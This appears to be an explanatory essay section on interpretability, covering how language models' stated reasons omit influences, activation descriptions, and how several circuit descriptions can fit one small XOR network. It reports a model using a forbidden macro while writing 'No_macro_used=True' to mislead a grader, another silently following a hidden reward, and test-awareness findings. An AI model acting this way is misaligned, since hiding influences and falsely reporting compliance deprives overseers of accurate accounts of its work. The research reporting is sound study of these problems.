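Programmers also write notes on what has changed between two versions of a program. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such notes for models that had received further training. The descriptions could reveal the purpose of this training before the new model had generated any text. However, the best existing methods did better on a test of whether the training had made a model misbehave more widely.

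### A model's comments on itself

A language model can also write its reasons, either before its answer or when a user asks. This is like a program writing its own comments, except that a computer ignores comments, while a model reads its earlier reasoning as it writes the answer. These reasons can still leave out something that determined the answer.

To find such omissions, one can remove a suspected influence and run the model again. If the answer changes, the influence mattered, and one can check whether the model mentioned it. The omission rate is the share of influenced answers in which the model did not mention the influence.

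Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, an omission rate of 100 percent. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state, it gave more odd numbers. The test covered one artificial task, the user had asked for a number and not for reasons, and the researchers found that small changes to the prompt could change the behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the same omission rate for loan decisions.

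In another example from the same research, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and began its script with the line "No_macro_used=True", which is very close to a false code comment. Descriptions of the model's internal state referred to misleading whoever graded the work.

An omission is harder to confirm when it concerns what a model "believes". In some safety tests, the descriptions mentioned that the situation was a test, although the model never wrote this. They did so less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the internal state only reflected that a prompt sounds artificial, which it might. Their objection seems right, and repeating the test with different prompts may not be enough to show which explanation is correct.

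Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of internal states could at least replace the second run. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. The descriptions helped predict whether it would, but they stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. One possible reason is that the internal state contains little information about what the model would have done without the square.

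A lender that let a language model decide on loans and write the letters would therefore still need to run the model a second time, for example with the applicant's hospital debt deleted from the file.

### When several descriptions pass the same test

These tests can reject a bad comment, but more than one comment may pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer on their own. The units in each circuit could be read as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 descriptions in total.

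They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, changing the network's internal states and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly. When they repeated the experiments with other networks, every network had more than one possible reading of its circuits, and larger networks had many more readings than smaller ones.

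A network that one can build by hand shows how this happens. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let the network have four units:

g1 = max(0, a − b)

g2 = max(0, b − a)

g3 = max(0, a + b)

g4 = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network's score is 0.5·g1 + 0.5·g2 + 0.5·g3 − g4, and it outputs "true" if the score is above 0.25. The score is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. If we delete g3 and g4, every output is still correct, and we might write the comment "true if a without b, or b without a". The outputs also stay correct if we delete g1 and g2 instead, and then we might write "true if at least one, but not both". Each comment describes a circuit that is enough to produce the correct outputs, but the full network uses both circuits.

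One reply is that this does not matter as long as a description predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it works here for inputs of 0 and 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first circuit outputs "false" and the second "true". To predict what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, people need to know which circuit it uses.

A better reply is to make the tests stricter. A reader of Drori's post suggested switching off many different selections of the parts that supposedly don't matter, instead of all of them at once. In the example, deleting g3 and g4 together does no harm, but deleting only g4 makes the network answer "true" when both inputs are 1, so the comment that only g1 and g2 matter is wrong. Gao and colleagues also checked that their networks failed without the circuits they had found. The circuit of g1 and g2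 would not pass that check, because the network still works with only g3 and g4.

One can also look for a more abstract description that covers all the rivals, as the remainder theorem does for Clock and Pizza, but that description may be too abstract. In the example, the only one that obviously covers both circuits is "true if exactly one input is true", which specifies what the network computes but not how.

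Large models may have fewer rival descriptions because the same units have to perform many tasks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

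### Which comments exist so far

The kinds of comment that researchers can write depend heavily on the size of the network.

| Network | What the comments describe | How well they hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on one task | The method that the whole network uses | Well for clock addition. Recovered programs match at least 90 percent of answers, and some networks yield none |
| Sparse networks, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | How the network does one simple task | Well for a few circuits that people checked closely, but the search can also find misleading ones |
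| Two of these sparse networks | When a single weight matters | Reliable for 10 to 15 percent of nonzero weights |
| GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion weights | When a neuron is active | Good scores for about 0.3 percent of neurons |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The steps behind one answer | Useful for about a quarter of prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The themes of one internal state, and sometimes the training data behind a behaviour | Themes are fairly reliable, details often false |

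None of these methods has produced a guarantee that covers everything a large model will do, such as that it never approves a loan because of a higher debt. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and a test on ten text samples is weak evidence of how the model will handle an unusual new one. The lender can prove with two multiplications that its own network meets this guarantee.
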